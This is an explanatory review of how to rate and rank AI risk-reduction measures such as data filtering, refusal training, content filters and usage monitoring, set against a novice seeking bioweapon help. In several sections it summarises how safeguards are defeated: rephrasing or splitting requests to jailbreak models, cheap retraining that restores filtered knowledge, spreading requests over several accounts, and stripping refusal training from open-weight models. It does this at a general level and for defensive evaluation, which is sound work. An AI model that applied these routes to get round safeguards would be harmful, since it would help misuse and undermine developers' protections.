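# Ranking the strength of risk-reduction measures across the stages of AI development

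## Measures, stages and the meaning of strength

Companies that build general-purpose AI systems use many measures to reduce the risk of harm. They remove dangerous material from training data, train models to refuse certain requests, filter the inputs and outputs of running services, and close the accounts of people who misuse them. A measure here is one identifiable action or mechanism meant to lower the likelihood or severity of harm from an AI system. The literature also uses the words mitigation, safeguard and control. Because budgets and staff time are limited, developers, regulators and researchers want to know which measures reduce risk the most, so they rate and rank them. No ranking is generally accepted, and the existing ones rest on different kinds of evidence and often on different ideas of what "strong" means.

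A threat scenario is a description of who or what causes a harm and the steps that lead to it. In one example, a person with no laboratory training wants to make a biological weapon and turns for help to a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers and which users reach through a website or a programming interface. The novice asks the model for instructions, follows them, and comes back with questions when a procedure fails.

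The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, treats this scenario as serious but unsettled. It cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. It also reports that some experts think novices still face significant challenges in getting equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures. In 2025, several large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models with extra measures because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

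### One measure at each stage

An AI system's life can usefully be divided into six stages: data selection, pre-training, post-training, pre-release testing, deployment, and monitoring after release. A developer can act against the novice at every stage.

During data selection, developers gather and clean a large amount of text, much of it from the internet. They can remove documents on dangerous biology so that the model never learns their content. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-step filter to do this. A keyword list flagged documents containing two or more suspicious terms, and a small text classifier then scored those documents and removed any above a threshold. Roughly 92% of the documents passed the keyword check and skipped the classifier.

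Pre-training is the first and most expensive round of training. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and after each batch the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model" with broad knowledge and no particular tendency to withhold any of it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a measure for this stage that steers the adjustments to confine dangerous knowledge to a chosen subset of the parameters, which the developer can erase afterwards. In a trial on a model trained on Wikipedia, with biology standing in for dangerous knowledge, this technique removed the biology with less loss of other knowledge than filtering the articles did. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026)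 gives a reason to act this early, concluding from earlier research that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

Post-training makes the base model usable. Developers show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), or have people rate its outputs and then reward it for producing the kinds people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The obvious measure against the novice is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests for help with weapons.

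Before release, a developer can hire biosecurity specialists as a "red team" to try to get such help from the finished model. Testing doesn't change the model itself, so it reduces risk only if the developer responds to the results by delaying the release, retraining the model or adding other measures. This makes testing hard to rank.

Deployment means making the system available for use. At this stage the model is part of a larger system that includes a chat interface, perhaps a web search tool, and often a content filter. The filter is typically a second model that scores each request and answer and blocks those that look dangerous. After release, the developer can search usage records for patterns that no single message reveals, such as a forbidden task split into harmless-looking pieces, and cut off the account responsible.

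The boundaries between stages are a matter of convention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts six stages, but it treats combining models with other components as a separate stage and includes testing in post-training. The *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) groups at least fifteen steps into five phases, none of them named for testing. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses three stages. Moving a boundary can therefore change the meaning of a claim such as "post-training measures are the weakest". A measure's stage is also defined by when the developer installs it, which may be long before it has any effect. Data filtering, for example, happens months before release but makes a difference, if any, only when a novice types a question.

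### What strength is

The strength of a measure is how much it reduces the risk from a stated threat under stated conditions. Suppose the chance that the novice scenario ends in an attack were 2 in 1,000 without a content filter and 1 in 1,000 with it. The filter would halve the risk, leaving a residual risk of 1 in 1,000. Hardly anyone has figures like these for AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an association of leading developers, some companies and outside researchers have only begun to explore structured ways to turn tests of individual measures into estimates of residual risk. Raters mostly work from partial evidence, and they can easily end up judging something that is easier to observe than strength.

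Technical feasibility, meaning whether anyone can build the measure and make it run, is one such substitute. Tools that verify a model's safety properties from its internal workings would give evaluators unusually firm assurance, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current versions depend on assumptions and rarely perform as well as ordinary methods. If a rater gives such tools a low mark, someone deciding what to fund needs to know whether the rater thinks they would do little even if they worked, or thinks nobody can yet make them work.

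Maturity is how far a method has moved from experiment to settled practice. The Frontier Model Forum describes data filtering as a method with known limits. It lists targeted unlearning, which tries to delete specific knowledge from a trained model, among "exploratory" methods of uncertain effectiveness. A mature method is not necessarily stronger than an immature one, though its weaknesses may be better understood. Refusal training, for example, is standard practice, but the Forum reports that a few dozen harmful training examples can sometimes undo it.

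The number of developers who use a measure does not show how many harmful requests it stops. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* states that most leading labs include basic data filtering in their safety work, but companies adopt measures for many reasons, including convenience, imitation and wanting something to show a regulator.

A measure's cost does not show its strength, though it is perhaps the most tempting substitute because it can be expressed in numbers. The classifier stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model. Among content filters, the Frontier Model Forum lists a general language model prompted to act as a judge as usually the most expensive to run, followed by a purpose-trained classifier and then a "probe" (a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activity). Cost and strength are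 related, since a developer who saves money by using a smaller monitoring model may lose accuracy. But if a scale combines the two without making this clear, a cheap, weak measure can get the same score as an expensive, strong one, and readers cannot tell from the score which is which.

### The parts of strength

Even with those substitutes out of the way, strength is not one quantity. It has at least four parts.

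Coverage is the share of routes to harm that the measure acts on at all. A filter on a chatbot covers nothing if the same model is available unfiltered through a programming interface.

Reliability in ordinary use is how often a measure works when nobody is trying to defeat it. Refusal training is fairly reliable in this sense, since models usually refuse blunt requests for weapon instructions. Too much of it can make a model decline legitimate medical questions as well. Such over-refusal hurts users without making the measure weaker, but one setting often controls both strength and over-refusal, so a stricter threshold blocks more harmless requests along with more dangerous ones.

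Resistance to deliberate attack is how well a measure works when someone tries to get round it. Testers usually express it as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in a stated number of tries. A measure can perform much worse under attack than in ordinary use. The Frontier Model Forum reports that models which refuse a direct request may comply when a user rephrases it, splits it into steps or sets it in another context. Purpose-trained classifiers have done better in at least one case. Anthropic's withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to find a universal jailbreak, a prompting trick that works across many forbidden questions. Filters made by prompting a language model are easier to evade, for example by spreading a request over several accounts.

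Durability is how well a measure keeps working after someone modifies or retrains the model. Probes are weak on this because developers generally have to retrain them for each new model version, although retraining can be quick.

An average of these parts is informative for careless users, but the weakest route matters more against a determined one. For example, a filter might cover 80% of the routes by which the novice could get help and block 99% of plain requests on those routes. If novices tried routes at random, it would stop about 79% of attempts. But a person looking for a gap will not try routes at random, and the filter stops nothing on the uncovered 20%.

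A measure can be strong in one respect and weak in another, as data filtering shows. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by further training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The filtered models proved highly durable, resisting up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). This was more than ten times as much training as models protected by post-training measures could withstand, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was put directly into the prompt, as a web search tool might do. Adding a post-training method that scrambles the model's processing of harmful content helped with this weakness,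 but none of the defenses they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with information supplied in the prompt.

Any rating based on this experiment has the same limits as the experiment itself. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the team measured dangerous knowledge mainly with a public question set on harmless proxy topics. The experiment does not show whether a much larger model could reconstruct the missing material from the ordinary biology left in its training data. The Frontier Model Forum considers this kind of inference from benign data a limitation of filtering.

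### Why a rating needs a threat scenario

The strength of data filtering depends on what it is supposed to stop. The novice using a hosted model cannot normally alter the model's parameters, so the resistance to retraining that O'Brien and colleagues demonstrated matters little, while a built-in search tool could supply the information that was filtered out. If the developer instead publishes the parameters for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model, the novice or a more skilled friend can run it on a private machine. The developer's content filter, usage monitoring and account bans then no longer apply, and an afternoon's work may be enough to remove the refusal training. The same data filtering therefore moves from a middling position to somewhere near the top of the list.

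The ranking also depends on who is using the model. An expert who already has the key papers can paste them into the prompt and ask for help with the details, and a model that wasn't trained on those papers may still be able to help. Changing the source of harm changes the ranking more. If the worry is an AI agent that takes damaging actions on its own, one of the more useful measures is sandboxing, which means running the agent in a closed environment with restricted access to networks and files. Sandboxing does almost nothing to stop the novice, who only needs text from the model.

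The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to write down what their measures must prevent before they gather evidence, ideally including the threat actors they have in mind and any assumptions they are making. The institute also distinguishes between measures that stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of a system, measures that keep the wrong people from accessing it, and measures that keep the other two effective over time. Maintenance matters because a newly published jailbreak can weaken a filter even when neither the filter nor the model has changed. A rating therefore needs a date as well as a scenario, and the institute recommends regular reassessment.

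### Two catalogues of measures

Ranking measures requires a list of them, and the choice of list affects the ranking. Two catalogues from 2025 are convenient starting points, though their purposes differ considerably.

The larger one is from *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), by a group led from MIT. The group reviewed 13 frameworks that governments, standards bodies and research organisations published between 2023 and 2025, extracted 831 measures, and sorted all but 16 into four categories with 23 subcategories.

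| Category | Subcategories | Measures | Share | Largest subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 6 | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127), data governance (57), post-deployment monitoring (50) |
| Governance and oversight | 7 | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125), board structure and oversight (35) |
| Transparency and accountability | 6 | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44), system documentation (37) |
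| Technical and security | 4 | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38), model and infrastructure security (32) |

Grouping by stage was one of five arrangements the team tried. The others sorted measures by step in the risk-management process, by who carries them out, by the risk they address, and by whether they act on the technology or on human behaviour. No single arrangement fitted enough of the material. A blend of life-cycle stage and the technical-versus-human division fitted the most, so the team started from that blend and revised it three times as new documents introduced measures that did not fit. Stage still appears in subcategories such as staged deployment and post-deployment monitoring, but it is no longer the organising principle. A pure sequence of stages would be a poor fit for measures such as whistleblower protection and the duties of a company's board, which belong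 to no particular stage. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier account of the project from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, reports that the team accepted some loss of coherence in exchange for breadth and thought the rejected arrangements could still be useful.

A rater who wants to compare stages will have to re-sort the measures in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's database. Its public page, *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, puts filtering harmful content out of training data under data governance, an operational process, but puts deleting hazardous knowledge from a trained model under model safety engineering, a technical control. Both measures aim to produce a model without hazardous knowledge.

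The Frontier Model Forum keeps those two together. Its typology covers a narrower field: measures that act on models and the systems around them, against severe harm from weapons information, cyberattack and advanced autonomous behaviour. It leaves out corporate governance, organisational security and safety culture. It has five types, grouped by how a measure works:

- Capability limitation tries to keep dangerous knowledge or abilities out of the model, by data filtering or unlearning for example. A user can get round it by supplying the knowledge in a prompt or through further training.
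- Behavioural alignment leaves the ability in place and trains the model not to use it harmfully. Jailbreaks and small amounts of hostile retraining can defeat it, and developers lack reliable ways to measure how well it has worked.
- Detection and intervention covers filters, probes and human review, together with the response when they find something, from blocking an answer to calling the police. Setting them to catch more also means more false alarms.
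- Access control governs who may use the model and what the model itself may touch. Identity checks, gradual release and sandboxing fall here, with costs to privacy and convenience.
- Supporting ecosystem measures help others to defend themselves, for instance through better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They depend on action by people outside the company.

This list is more convenient for ranking technical measures against a scenario like the novice's, because each type of measure interrupts the path to harm in a different way. It is also the developers' own account of their practice. The Forum writes that developers currently rely more on post-deployment measures than on capability limitation because they can implement and assess the former more reliably. This is evidence about feasibility and use. It may also be a sound judgement of strength, but that would need separate support.

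The catalogues disagree most plainly about testing. It is the largest subcategory in the MIT taxonomy, but the Forum treats it as the way to find out whether the other measures work, not as a type of measure itself.

That gap is a reason not to read the MIT counts as a ranking. Two documents, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and one from the British government, supply 373 of the 831 entries, about 45%, so the totals partly reflect how finely those two divide their advice. Model alignment, the subcategory that contains reinforcement learning from human feedback, has nine entries, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes that technique as the main method by which developers fine-tune models. Saeri and colleagues state that frequency need not reflect importance or adoption. They did not assess effectiveness or cost, and they found that many of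 the measures do not specify a risk, so a rater has to supply the threat scenario.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) extends the MIT taxonomy using 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, which were used to record how companies and others reportedly responded. Some responses did not fit the MIT categories, so the researchers added four more, including legal enforcement and financial controls. Response types new to the taxonomy made up between 37% and 42% of the labels, depending on the database. Another of the added categories, "Avoidance & Denial", was included because organisations do respond that way, although the researchers argue that such responses can prolong people's exposure to harm.

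## The engineering rule that built-in safety comes first

Product-safety engineers rank risk-reduction measures, and some researchers have applied their ranking to AI. The designer first makes the product itself safe, then adds protection against any remaining danger, and only then relies on warning people.

### The three steps

The rule appears in Guide 51, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which two international standards organisations wrote for the committees that draft standards for products and systems. It sets this order of priority:

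1. Inherently safe design, which means changing the design or operating characteristics of a product to eliminate a hazard (a potential source of harm) or reduce the risk.
2. Guards and protective devices, which stand between people and a hazard that remains.
3. Information for users, such as instructions and warnings.

An office paper shredder can have all three kinds of measure. A slot too narrow for a finger is inherently safe design. A switch that stops the blades when somebody lifts the lid is a protective device. A label telling parents to keep children away is information.

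Built-in safety comes first because protection that belongs to the product's own characteristics is likely to keep working once people start using the product. Even well-designed guards can fail, people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. The narrow slot protects a child who cannot read the label, and nobody can tape it down as they might the switch.

ISO/IEC require a designer to add guards wherever a design change cannot reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough, and do not allow a warning to replace either measure. The designer then estimates the remaining risk and repeats the process until that risk is tolerable. Standards should also include ways to check that the measures work. The order of the steps is based on general experience with how protection fails. It helps a designer decide where to look first, but does not quantify the strength of any particular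 measure.

Workplace safety has a longer version of this rule, the *Hierarchy of Controls* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Its five levels are eliminating the hazard, substituting something safer, engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation, administrative controls such as training and job rotation, and personal protective equipment. The first three rank higher because they work without much effort from workers, whereas a respirator protects only someone who wears it correctly every time. Elimination and substitution can be the hardest to introduce into an existing process, but they may be the simplest and cheapest while the process is still being designed. A substitute can also bring new risks, which the employer has to compare with the old ones.

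Both schemes mostly assume that people near the hazard want to avoid it. Workers may forget their respirators, for example, but they don't want to inhale the solvent. ISO/IEC do tell designers to plan for foreseeable misuse, which they define as the result of "readily predictable human behaviour". The users they mention include children, elderly people and people with disabilities. But the novice who wants a biological weapon is seeking the hazard itself and will work to get past the protection.

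### Carrying the order over to AI

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) apply this order to AI. They sort measures by the level at which each acts, starting with the training data, and treat the level as an indication of relative effectiveness.

| Level | What the measure acts on | Examples | Nearest step in Guide 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The material the model learns from | Filtering training data | Inherently safe design |
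| Model | The behaviour of the trained model | Fine-tuning on human feedback, unlearning | Between design and guard |
| System | The software around the model and its operation | Monitoring, content filters, steering the model's internal activity as it runs | Guards and protective devices |
| Ecosystem | What people outside the company know and can do | Documentation, incident reports | Information for users |

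Ziosi and colleagues draw the parallel with inherently safe design only for the data level. The other entries in the last column are the closest matches available, and the match is poor at the model level. Refusal training technically meets the definition of inherently safe design because it changes how the product operates. But it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, so it works more like a guard.

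The case for putting data-level measures at the top rests on four premises:

1. Protection built into a product outlasts guards and instructions.
2. Acting early in AI development, especially on the training data, builds protection in.
3. Knowledge that a developer removes from the training data stays out of the model.
4. A developer can remove the dangerous knowledge and keep the useful knowledge.

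The first claim generalises from long experience with machines, and there is little reason to dispute it there. The other three are about AI, and Ziosi and colleagues do not assume they are true. They find data filtering appealing because it comes early and resembles inherently safe design. However, they say its value depends on reducing risk reliably and demonstrably, and they list how to do that as an unsolved problem.

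### Early is not the same as built in

The definition of inherently safe design does not mention a stage. ISO/IEC place all three steps in the design phase, with additional measures once the product is in use. The shredder's designer decides on the slot, the switch and the label before the first machine is sold, so a design change and a guard do not differ in timing.

The same goes for AI. A developer who plans the logging of user activity before training begins has still only prepared a monitoring tool. Taking the web browser away from an AI agent, even a year after release, changes the system's operating characteristics and closes a route to harm at the source. If data filtering counts as inherently safe design, that is because it changes what the model can do.

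A more serious doubt is whether what filtering removes is a hazard at all. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares AI developers' safety frameworks with traditional safety engineering, which judges a product in the setting where people use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies to frail residents, while in a factory the most important control on the same robot may be a way to disable its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. The paper argues that the capabilities in the AI frameworks, such as a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself, are not hazards or failure modes in the engineer's sense. That ability could contribute to many harms, but it could also just use up computing power on pictures of cats or help in the search for biological signs of cancer, so an engineer cannot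 assess the risk without knowing the application.

This objection is strongest against attempts to remove broad abilities. It is weaker when a threat scenario supplies much of the missing context. But even in the novice scenario, the hazard lies only partly in the model. The information may still be on the web, and the novice still needs equipment and materials. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool could supply what the filter removed, a person could use that tool directly, so the model is likely to add little. Filtering changes the design of only one component, so how much risk it removes depends on what else the novice can get.

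### How long the removal lasts

The removal lasts well in ordinary use. Nobody has to maintain it, and O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on innocuous text left it intact but weakened the post-training defences they tested. This matches the reasoning behind Guide 51, which is mostly about wear, neglect and predictable carelessness.

Filtering faces a harder test when someone tries to put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the resistance they measured does not represent much training in absolute terms. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps of retraining can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing that filter would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming a suitable dataset is available.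 They reversed filtering in their own models of protein sequences for under $80.

If computing is this cheap, most of the protection has to come from the difficulty of finding the right data. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents. Its creators reported spending more than $200,000 on it and related datasets and tests. Truly dangerous material might be harder to collect because it would take rarer expertise, but nobody has established how much effort it would take or how well a rougher collection would work. The protein models lack even this protection because most of the relevant sequences are public.

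The third premise therefore holds quite well for a hosted model, apart from material that users paste into the prompt. For an open-weight model, it holds only while that material stays hard to collect, so a high durability rating for data filtering depends partly on how scarce such documents are. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data that would restore the ability. In Guide 51's terms, this would mean adding a guard to the design change.

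### Separating dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge

The developer wants to separate helpful uses from harmful ones, but a filter sorts only text. The same virology paper can help a vaccine researcher and an attacker, and its content doesn't indicate who will ask about it.

Filtering training data can partly separate neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed much of the medical knowledge from small models while largely preserving biology. They filtered individual tokens because models can learn from fragments inside otherwise unrelated documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from short French phrases scattered through English text. Deleting every document that contains such a fragment also removes a great deal of harmless material.

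The drawbacks of filtering depend on how strict the filter is. When O'Brien and colleagues used their keyword list without the classifier, it discarded 8.42% of the pre-training documents, and they warn that removing so much could affect the model in ways standard tests miss. As an alternative for hosted models, they suggest keeping dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful applications) in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users. Access would then depend on who the user is, which a filter applied months before release cannot take into account.

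**Specialised weapons knowledge** is the promising target for data filtering. It is precise, and a model learns it from a small subset of the training documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering worked in their experiments for these two reasons. Removing such knowledge also need not interfere with later safety training. In the *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* experiments, models trained with medical text filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did.

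**Offensive text** is different because a model can compose an insult from ordinary vocabulary, without rare facts, and filtering may even backfire. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers added text from 4chan, a web forum with a lot of abusive content, to the training data. The base models became more toxic as the amount of 4chan text rose, but after the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on more of this text produced less toxic output. The researchers suggest that a model needs some internal representation of toxicity before later measures can push it away from toxic output. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on text filtered to remove harmful content, and found no consistent gain in resistance to retraining. ISO/IEC anticipate the general problem in a clause asking designers to take care that a measure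 against one risk does not create another intolerable risk.

**Offensive coding skill**, the ability to write software that breaks into computers, probably belongs nearer to offensive text. This is an inference, since O'Brien and colleagues ran their filtering experiments on biology, and Ziosi and colleagues contrast complex scientific or engineering knowledge with simpler tendencies such as toxicity. A developer can remove published attack code and hacking tutorials, but finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same understanding of software as finding one to repair, and a model can acquire that understanding from ordinary programming text. Removing enough of that text to matter would make the model a poor programmer. Narrow facts, such as the workings of an obscure industrial controller, might still be worth filtering.

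If this is right, data filtering should rank high against biological misuse by novices and much lower against AI-assisted hacking, where controls on access and on the running system would matter more. Because developers can control some capabilities through data but not others, Ziosi and colleagues question more generally whether anyone can select AI measures by expected effectiveness in advance, as the engineering order requires. The order is still a reasonable starting point for untested measures, but test results should override it once they exist.

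### Measures that depend on a response

Ziosi and colleagues say that, at the system level, monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation and does not reduce risk directly. It helps only if an alert leads in time to a response such as human review, a restriction on the account or the withdrawal of a faulty version. Similarly, some industrial presses have a light beam across the opening and stop when a hand breaks it. If the beam were connected only to a logbook, it would detect the hand just as accurately but would not protect the operator.

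Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the conversations in which a novice is getting dangerous help, and staff intervene early enough in 10% of the flagged cases. Only 9% of such conversations are then interrupted in time. Raising the detection rate to 99% would add less than one percentage point, while raising the rate of timely intervention to 50% would bring the total to 45%. A rating based only on the monitor's detection rate would lead the developer to improve the wrong thing. An automatic filter avoids the delay of waiting for staff because it blocks a dangerous answer as soon as it detects one.

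Documentation reduces risk less directly. A model card, a published summary of a model's intended uses, test results and limitations, doesn't change the model. It reduces risk if, for example, a hospital reads about a limitation and decides against using the model for diagnosis. The hospital would need the sections on limitations and evaluation, but Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that developers leave these two and the section on environmental impact blank more often than any others.

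Incident reports come later still, after something has gone wrong. They can limit further harm and expose weaknesses in existing measures, but Ziosi and colleagues write that only a small fraction of recorded AI incidents lead to any observable response. The researchers suggest linking reports more closely to action, for instance with emergency procedures for rolling back a release and channels for alerting developers and regulators to critical vulnerabilities.

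Indirect measures can be strong, and surveyed experts have ranked incident reporting highly. ISO/IEC put information last because users might not follow it. That is a good reason to expect little from a warning beneath a chat window, but a weaker reason to dismiss an incident report, which may reach developers and regulators who can change the product. A single report of a new jailbreak could lead several companies to strengthen their filters. When the engineers' third step is applied to AI, its strength depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it.

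### Acting early and correcting late

Software security has its own argument for early action, called "shift left" because it moves security work towards the start of a development timeline that runs from left to right. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) apply it to AI in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. They observe that policy proposals lean heavily towards testing finished models and fixing whatever the tests reveal, and they expect testing and fixing to become harder as models grow more powerful and complex. They favour early measures including written safety requirements, more careful selection of training data and research into safer model designs.

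Much of the argument is about cost. Ee and colleagues quote the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as saying that addressing security earlier generally reduces the effort and expense of reaching the same level of protection. They compare discovering a problem late to finding that the steel rods in a completed skyscraper are defective. The institute separately claims that early work can also produce stronger security. Lower cost is a good reason to start early, but it is not evidence that early measures are stronger. Early action does have one advantage that late action cannot match, because some attacks happen during development. For instance, someone who plants corrupted examples in the training data has done the damage before any filter on the finished service starts running.

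The skyscraper comparison fits large AI models only in part. Changing what went into pre-training means repeating the most expensive part of development, so a problem discovered late is costly to fix. But the same expense makes an early decision hard to revise. A developer chooses a data filter for the threats known at the time, and if a new threat emerges after release, the developer cannot change the filter's effect on that model without repeating pre-training. The developer of a hosted model can still retrain a content filter, lower the limit on requests per account, withdraw a feature or shut the model down.

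Ee and colleagues accept this and call such steps "deployment corrections". They argue that developers need them because assessments before release may miss some risks, and because later improvements, new uses and connections to other software can introduce more. Developers need to prepare for these corrections early. If programmers think about security logs only at the end, the code may record important events in a form that is hard to interpret, and the staff who respond to alerts will have little useful information.

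Corrections made during deployment do not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Any protection the developer wants those copies to have must be built into the model by release, even if a later measure would have been stronger on a hosted service.

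## How engineers build a rating scale

Ziosi and colleagues count ranking risk-reduction efforts among the established uses of risk management, because it helps an organisation decide where to put its resources. The engineers' order of design change, guard and warning sorts measures only into broad kinds. A developer can't use it to choose between improving a content filter and improving the team that reviews flagged accounts, because both are guards. For a finer ranking, engineers score individual failures or measures against written criteria.

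### From a threat scenario to a score

Engineers start by describing a threat scenario precisely enough that all the raters picture the same thing. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how thieves might copy a model's weights (its learned parameters) and how a company could stop them, the American research organisation RAND asked experts to score how feasible each method of attack was for different kinds of attacker. It told them to imagine a single present-day operation by the most capable attacker of each kind against an average technology company with only basic security. Without such instructions, two experts who agreed about the facts could give very different scores if one imagined a single attempt and the other a long campaign. An attack with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

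Next, the team lists the measures at each stage, including any the developer does not use yet. The entries should be similar in scope. If "monitoring" is one entry while input filters, output filters and probes each get their own, the raters will be comparing a whole category with single tools.

The team then writes a description for every score. For resistance to deliberate attack, an invented five-point scale might read:

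1. A first-time user gets round the measure by rephrasing a request.
2. A trick from a public forum works with small changes.
3. A skilled tester needs a few days to find a way round.
4. A skilled team needs several weeks.
5. Skilled teams have tried for months without success.

This is an ordinal scale, meaning its numbers show only order. A 4 is better than a 2 but not twice as good, and the step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. The agree-or-disagree scales in expert surveys are also ordinal. Written descriptions still leave room for judgement, but they make it easier to tell whether two raters disagree about the measure or only about the meaning of "strong".

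The raters score separately before discussion so that a confident colleague does not sway the others. Studies often compromise on this. RAND, for example, collected initial estimates from its experts, showed them the tentative results, asked for corrections and then held workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack methods, so it is hard to know whether an unchallenged score had wide support or just attracted little interest. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests a Delphi survey for some estimates. In a Delphi survey, experts answer over several rounds, usually anonymously, and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

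To reconcile the scores, the team has to find out why they differ. One rater may have misread a description or may know of an incident that the others missed, and a short conversation can settle either. If the raters still disagree, the team should report it. RAND threw out claims that a type of attacker could not feasibly carry out an attack if there were documented cases of such attackers doing so. It then placed each final score at a rough "center of mass" of the remaining opinions and reported where they differed. The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, such as password cracking, but differed widely over physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and the bribery or blackmail of staff. They also agreed more about attacks by amateurs and criminals than about attacks by states.

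Each score also needs a note of the evidence behind it. In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) ask evaluators to distinguish between having no evidence about whether a company does something and having evidence that it does not. The same distinction is useful for technical measures, since a filter may have no known jailbreak because it is strong or because nobody has tried to break it. Campos and colleagues recommend keeping a continuously updated risk register that lists, for each risk, the person responsible, the level of risk before and after mitigation, and how effective the measures are.

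Finally, the team checks whether small changes reorder the list. It can move each score up or down by one, alter each weight, and leave out each rater in turn. If a small change swaps two measures, the team should report a tie. In an example from outside AI, *Detecting the Failures Nobody Sees* ranks equipment failures at an institute that trains health workers through simulation. The top priority was a failure to record a practical exam, which staff might not notice until they needed the recording. Ranking by severity alone or by frequency alone would have reversed that priority, so the result depended on counting detectability.

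### Measuring agreement between raters

Kendall's W is a common measure of how closely several raters agree on an order. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every rater produced the same ranking. With *m* raters and *n* measures, the formula is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Each measure's ranks add up to a total, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. S is largest when all the raters agree, because one measure then gets every first place and another every last place. W is S divided by that maximum.

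In this invented example, three raters rank five measures against the novice who seeks help with a biological weapon from a hosted model:

| Measure | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Identity checks | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Usage monitoring | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Refusal training | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Data filtering | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

The average total is 9, so the differences are −5, −3, −1, 4 and 5. Their squares add up to 76, and W is 12 × 76 / (9 × 120), or about 0.84.

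That W is high, but less so than it looks, because *m* raters who ranked at random would produce an average W of 1/*m*, or 0.33 for three raters. A reader therefore needs to know how many raters there were. The formula also needs a correction for ties, which are likely when the ranks come from a five-point scale. W ignores the level of the scores, so two raters can agree perfectly on the order even if one marks everything two points higher. High agreement also doesn't show that the rankings are accurate, since raters who have all read the same few papers may share the same mistake.

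### Failure mode and effects analysis

The best-known scoring worksheet in engineering is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for AI developers, traces it to a US military procedure of 1949 and its use in the car industry to Ford in the 1970s. A team divides a product or process into parts or steps and asks how each could fail. For each "failure mode" it writes down the effect, the cause and the existing means of noticing the problem. It then gives three scores from 1 to 10:

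- Severity is how bad the effect would be.
- Occurrence is how likely the cause is to arise.
- Detection is how likely existing checks are to miss the failure, so 10 is the worst score here too.

The product of the three is the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first and scores them again after adding a measure. Because the worksheet rates failures, a measure's strength appears only as the difference between the scores before and after it was added. For instance, if a new filter lowered the occurrence of a failure from 6 to 3 while severity stayed at 9 and detection at 4, the product of the three scores would fall from 216 to 108.

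Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA to a system that generates images from text. They covered three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with filters, and use by an artist. Their information came from interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such systems and from workshops with 15 artists. For a filter meant to remove sensitive data from the training set, they gave these scores:

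| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering takes place | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| The filter misses some sensitive data | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| The filter also removes harmless data | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |

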